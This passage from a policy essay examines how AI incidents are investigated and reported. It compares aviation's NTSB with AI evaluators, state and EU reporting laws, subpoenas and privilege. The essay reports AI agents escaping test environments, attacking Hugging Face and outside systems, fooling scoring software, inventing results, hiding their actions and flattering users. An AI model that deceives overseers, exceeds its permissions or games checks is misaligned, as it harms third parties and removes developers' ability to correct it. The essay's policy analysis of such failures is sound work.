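| Scope | Anything that contributed, including decisions by regulators and employers | Seven questions about the agents | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate agreed task for each assessor |
| Records and models | Wreckage, recordings and documents | Transcripts and messages, but not the main model | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, tests and records |
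| Staff | Interviews with anyone relevant | Nine researchers | Staff encouraged to talk freely | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof to publish what staff say |
| Time | About a year for the Washington collision | Six days on site | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Money | Public funds | No payment, free use of models | No payment for the work published in November, free use of models | No payment to Transluce |
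| Control over the report | The NTSB | OpenAI could redact non-public information | No veto, redactions in set categories | OpenAI can request redactions |

Anthropic's terms come closest to aviation's, but Anthropic can still withdraw them. The company compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners get their authority from the state, though, so a bank can't remove them if it dislikes their findings. The NTSB is also protected from dismissal by those it investigates, and it can require witnesses to testify.

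Aviation doesn't always work the way its column in the table describes. The FAA repeatedly failed to give the NTSB information it had promised, and the party system lets manufacturers with a stake in the outcome take part in the fact-finding. Embedded evaluators also have an advantage over crash investigators because they are there before anything goes wrong. An evaluator working at OpenAI in May with the access METR now has at Anthropic might have heard about the message board and asked who else knew.

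Outside investigators who were involved before an incident can also have a conflict of interest, which the NTSB's separation from the FAA prevents. For example, METR has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring. If METR approves a monitor that later misses an attack, the investigation would have to examine METR's approval, so a different organization should conduct it.

Government investigators can face the same conflict. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests of Claude Mythos 5 run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute published its own report on August 4, and an independent report appeared alongside Anthropic's in October. The institute doesn't answer to Anthropic, which makes it a useful check on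 the company. But it had deliberately given the model internet access, a practice it has since stopped, so its own choices also needed investigating.

### The failures that nobody publishes

Neither Google nor Meta appears to have published an account of a model's misbehavior as detailed as the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, although Google's engineers wrote much of the guidance on postmortems. xAI has published short explanations rather than full investigations.

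METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and The Decoder says they came from all the major companies. The agents escaped from test environments, invented results and in some cases tried to hide what they had done. Very few incidents of this kind have led to a public postmortem.

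Counting published accounts is therefore a bad way to compare companies. A company that has 40 serious incidents and publishes four of them looks the same from outside as one that has four and publishes them all. The number of reports NASA receives from pilots is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If readers treat each postmortem as a mark against the company that wrote it, a company best protects its reputation by publishing none.

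The failures that become public are also unusual. Users had already noticed when GPT-4o flattered them, Grok praised Hitler and Claude Code got worse, so the companies could hardly stay silent. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Companies deserve credit for volunteering some failures, such as OpenAI's pause of its long-task model and Anthropic's break-ins. But a company has more reason to volunteer a failure once it has a repair to describe, which makes failures look easier to fix than they are.

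A published postmortem doesn't show what the internal one was like. Google's engineers write internal postmortems for colleagues who can fix the problem, whereas an AI developer writes a public one for customers, competitors and possibly courts. A company might investigate thoroughly but publish only a vague summary, or publish a polished account of one incident while ignoring many others.

Embedded evaluators could answer some of these questions without revealing secrets. An evaluator with the full list of a company's internal incidents could choose 20 at random and report how many had a written postmortem, how many the public had heard about, and how many of the promised fixes the company had finished. The company would have to keep a complete list, which is the systematic logging that METR asked for in July.

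## Legal duties to report and legal risks of candor

A complete list of a company's incidents would help outside evaluators, but also anyone suing the company. Other developers can learn from a candid postmortem how to avoid a failure, but a prosecutor can use it to show what the company's staff knew and when. Laws now require AI developers to report a few of the worst failures to governments. Companies decide for themselves whether to disclose other failures, weighing the benefit to others against the legal risk.

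### How a postmortem becomes evidence

To win a negligence suit in the United States, a plaintiff generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. A good postmortem timeline provides much of that proof. For example, OpenAI's account shows that staff saw agents using the internet without permission more than six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally let a plaintiff use a company's statements against it. Because jurors read those statements already knowing how badly things turned out, a passage meant to explain why a decision seemed reasonable may persuade them that it was unreasonable.

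Action items have more legal protection than the rest of a postmortem. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops plaintiffs from using a repair to prove that a company had been negligent, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. But in *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court held that the rule does not cover tests and reports that follow an accident. If a developer adds a missing monitor after a failure, plaintiffs generally can't use that fix to prove negligence, but they may be able to use the postmortem's explanation of why the monitor was missing.

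### What developers have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of a reportable event as SB 53 and will take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

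California and New York require a report of any "critical safety incident," which means one of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must help make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.
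- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold for reporting, and serious harm to one person can be enough to meet it. The duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay." An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which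 both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds specific deadlines.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
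| Contents | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same | Under the code, the chain of events, a root cause analysis and the developer's response |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

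Both states also require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A report to California or New York can contain much less than a postmortem. The developer doesn't have to explain the causes or promise a fix, so it could comply fully without helping anyone learn from the failure. The European code is closer to Google's template and also covers relevant data on near misses, but these reports go to officials, not to other developers. California will publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. With so few frontier developers, it will be hard to include useful details without revealing which company was involved.

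The confidentiality rules keep reports from the public, but not from law enforcement. California may pass a report to other state agencies or the federal government, and New York's office must consider sending it to the state attorney general. Section 1154(b) keeps the NTSB's reports out of damages suits, but neither state law does this for the reports it covers.

### Which failures would have qualified

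The table below applies the laws' definitions to failures that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, including some that happened before the laws applied. Apart from the California officials' view of the Hugging Face incident, the answers are interpretations of the legal texts, not rulings.

| Failure | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's worse answers in 2025 and 2026 | No | No |
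| GPT-4o's flattery | Almost certainly not | Possibly, if it contributed to a death or serious harm to health |
| OpenAI's long-task model exceeding its instructions | Probably not | Probably not |
| OpenAI's models attacking Hugging Face | No, according to California officials | Arguable |
| Claude models breaking into outside systems | Probably not | Arguable |

The Hugging Face case shows how high the American threshold is. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, reports the officials' view that the incident did not require a report. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could have applied. The agents made extensive efforts to fool OpenAI's scoring software, but it is debatable whether that software counts as "controls or monitoring" and whether the deception showed a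 higher catastrophic risk. Disguising a malicious change to Hugging Face's code wouldn't count, because the clause covers only deception of the developer.

OpenAI asked California on August 21 to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* treats this as the gap that exempted the incident from disclosure. But the law doesn't exempt unreleased models, and its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The harm threshold was probably the bigger obstacle to disclosure, though a model early in training might also fall short of the law's 10²⁶ calculations. OpenAI's proposal would also address the harm threshold, because it defines a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. That definition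 would cover the Hugging Face incident and probably some of Anthropic's break-ins. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that the change might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors, which is possible even if the proposal is a good one.

OpenAI notified European authorities, according to GovAI, but it may not have been obliged to. The AI Act excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and an unreleased model ran most of the agents in the attack. It's also unclear whether stealing four private code repositories is "serious harm to property," though the deadlines in the code suggest that its drafters expected some cyberattacks to qualify. The relevant European duties applied immediately to models that reached the market from August 2025 on. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* gives August 2027 as the start date, but that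 deadline is for models already on the market before August 2025.

Shorter deadlines would have made little difference after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on July 20, because it told the public the next day. They would matter more for early warnings. If the June 27 alert had been reportable, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 30, before the breach began on July 11. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, during the attack. A regulator would still have had to recognize the danger and respond.

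GPT-4o's flattery is the hardest case to classify. Families have sued OpenAI over deaths that they link to ChatGPT. The European definition of a reportable incident includes indirect harm to a single person, but the American laws count a death only if it results from stolen weights, a loss of control or a catastrophic risk. A model that flatters people because its developer rewarded approval doesn't clearly fit any of these three categories.

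California may widen its rules. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, which are not law, include broader incident reporting, mandatory independent oversight and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, also concludes that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

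### Protection for employees who report

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

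The protection is strong, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who came across a message board full of AI agents would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

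SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. It covers disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem, but it does not list journalists or outside evaluators. An employee who speaks frankly to METR, even while METR is working inside the company, may therefore have no protection under this part of the law. Tomek Korbak says he was fired over communications with METR, and whatever the full facts of the case, his account shows why this gap could matter.

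New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. The EU's general directive protecting whistleblowers has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026.

These laws protect people who report a danger or a violation, but they don't protect engineers who admit their own mistakes, as the Aviation Safety Reporting System does for pilots. If the responder who let the June 27 run continue told the attorney general about it, OpenAI could still punish the responder for that decision, though it might not be able to punish them for disclosing it.

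### Subpoenas and other demands

On August 3, 2026, the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked the company to preserve its records, including any internal review and any concerns that staff had raised about testing, and warned of court sanctions if it lost evidence. They also demanded that nobody face retaliation for protected whistleblowing, and asked OpenAI to stop evaluations that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them responsibly.

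Alabama went further on August 20, when its Attorney General issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) under the state's consumer protection law. Among its 16 requests, the subpoena orders OpenAI to identify every employee involved in the attack or the testing that led to it. Another request covers everyone who has raised a concern about the safety or security of *any* model testing, with no limit on dates. For each person, the subpoena requires contact details such as a home or business address, phone number and email.

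The subpoena demands the names that a blameless investigation leaves out, which could either protect employees who raise concerns or discourage them. The Next Web thinks the demand and the letter's whistleblower clause work together, presumably because a company would find it harder to retaliate against people the state already knows about. But an employee who raised a worry with a manager may not want to become a witness, and others who see this happen might keep their worries out of writing, or to themselves.

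Alabama used OpenAI's own disclosure in its subpoena, which defines the incident partly by the company's July blog post and quotes the post in two requests. The subpoena also quotes a Reuters story based on people familiar with OpenAI's practices, so saying nothing would not have protected the company. On the day Alabama announced the subpoena, OpenAI promised to publish its findings, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). It published them two days later, though the legal threat may still have affected what it left out.

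State attorneys general can also subpoena developers over model behavior that no incident law applies to. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. The subpoena covers ChatGPT's sycophancy, along with advertising, user engagement and the treatment of minors, according to Harvey (2026), *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Florida has opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI bears responsibility for a shooting at Florida State University, after prosecutors reviewed the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

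The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. In a deception case, investigators can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time, and a dated internal postmortem makes that comparison easy. A company that investigates honestly in private but reassures the public faces the greatest risk.

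### Investigations run through lawyers

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to what employees told company lawyers during an internal investigation. The work-product doctrine gives some protection to material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so a plaintiff can still demand the server logs or ask an engineer under oath what happened.

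Outside counsel retained some of the investigators who worked on OpenAI's Hugging Face inquiry. This arrangement is common after a security breach and isn't evidence of a cover-up. It gives the company a better argument for withholding the investigators' notes, interviews and drafts. Although the report is public, OpenAI could still claim privilege over any interview in which a responder explained the June 27 decision. This is one possible reason the report doesn't explain the decision, though nothing public confirms it.

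The argument for privilege doesn't always succeed. After a 2019 breach at Capital One, the bank's law firm brought in the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, because the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. Alabama's subpoena requires OpenAI to list the date, author and recipients of every document it withholds, and its basis for claiming privilege.

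Privilege can make an investigation less useful to the company's own engineers. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed people who handle data breaches and found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and strictly limit which employees see the findings. Some lawyers ask for no written report, whereas Google's practice is to write postmortems.

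The privilege also belongs to the company, not the employee. After an engineer speaks openly to the company's lawyer, the company can waive the privilege and give the interview to prosecutors. It might do so to earn credit for cooperating, even if that harms the engineer.

### Proposals for an investigation board

For about a decade, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has called for a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the NTSB. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Dixon and Frase propose combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public. METR's July 2026 plan would also bring in independent investigators. GovAI argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that anyone reports incidents, investigates them independently or uses the lessons across the industry. It notes that even the European system doesn't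 require an outside investigation.

The United States briefly had a similar board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, created by a 2021 executive order. It published reports on several major incidents, including a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. But it had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members in January 2025. To be harder to dismantle, an AI board would need to be established by statute.

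The 44 incidents that METR documented at four companies are enough to start a confidential database of near misses, though few would deserve a full investigation. The database would include only incidents that people noticed. The objection that there are too few comparable incidents, and that models change too fast for old lessons to apply, was more convincing before 2026. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed, within weeks of each other, that models had escaped from tests and attacked real systems.

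Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. An investigator might need to see how a company trains its best model, and competitors would learn a lot from a full account of the causes. Aviation has a similar problem with aircraft designs, and the NTSB manages it by seeing everything and publishing what it needs to explain the accident. A similar arrangement for AI would let a public board decide what to redact, instead of the company, as happens now.

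The strongest objection is to immunity, which a board doesn't require. Hugging Face did nothing wrong, and it would be unfair if OpenAI could avoid paying for the damage by filing a report. Companies would also have less reason to prevent incidents if they knew reporting would erase their liability. A law could keep the board's conclusions out of damages suits, as in aviation, while leaving victims free to sue and to prove their case from logs, messages and testimony.

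Individual employees have a better claim to protection than the company does. A responder who misjudges an alert gains nothing from the mistake and can lose a career over it, whereas a developer profits from running its tests quickly and can afford to compensate the people it harms. A confidential system could therefore protect employees from discipline or penalties for honest mistakes they report promptly, with exceptions for recklessness and deliberate harm, without giving the company similar protection. It would also have to limit access to the names of people who report, since a subpoena like Alabama's could otherwise undo that protection.
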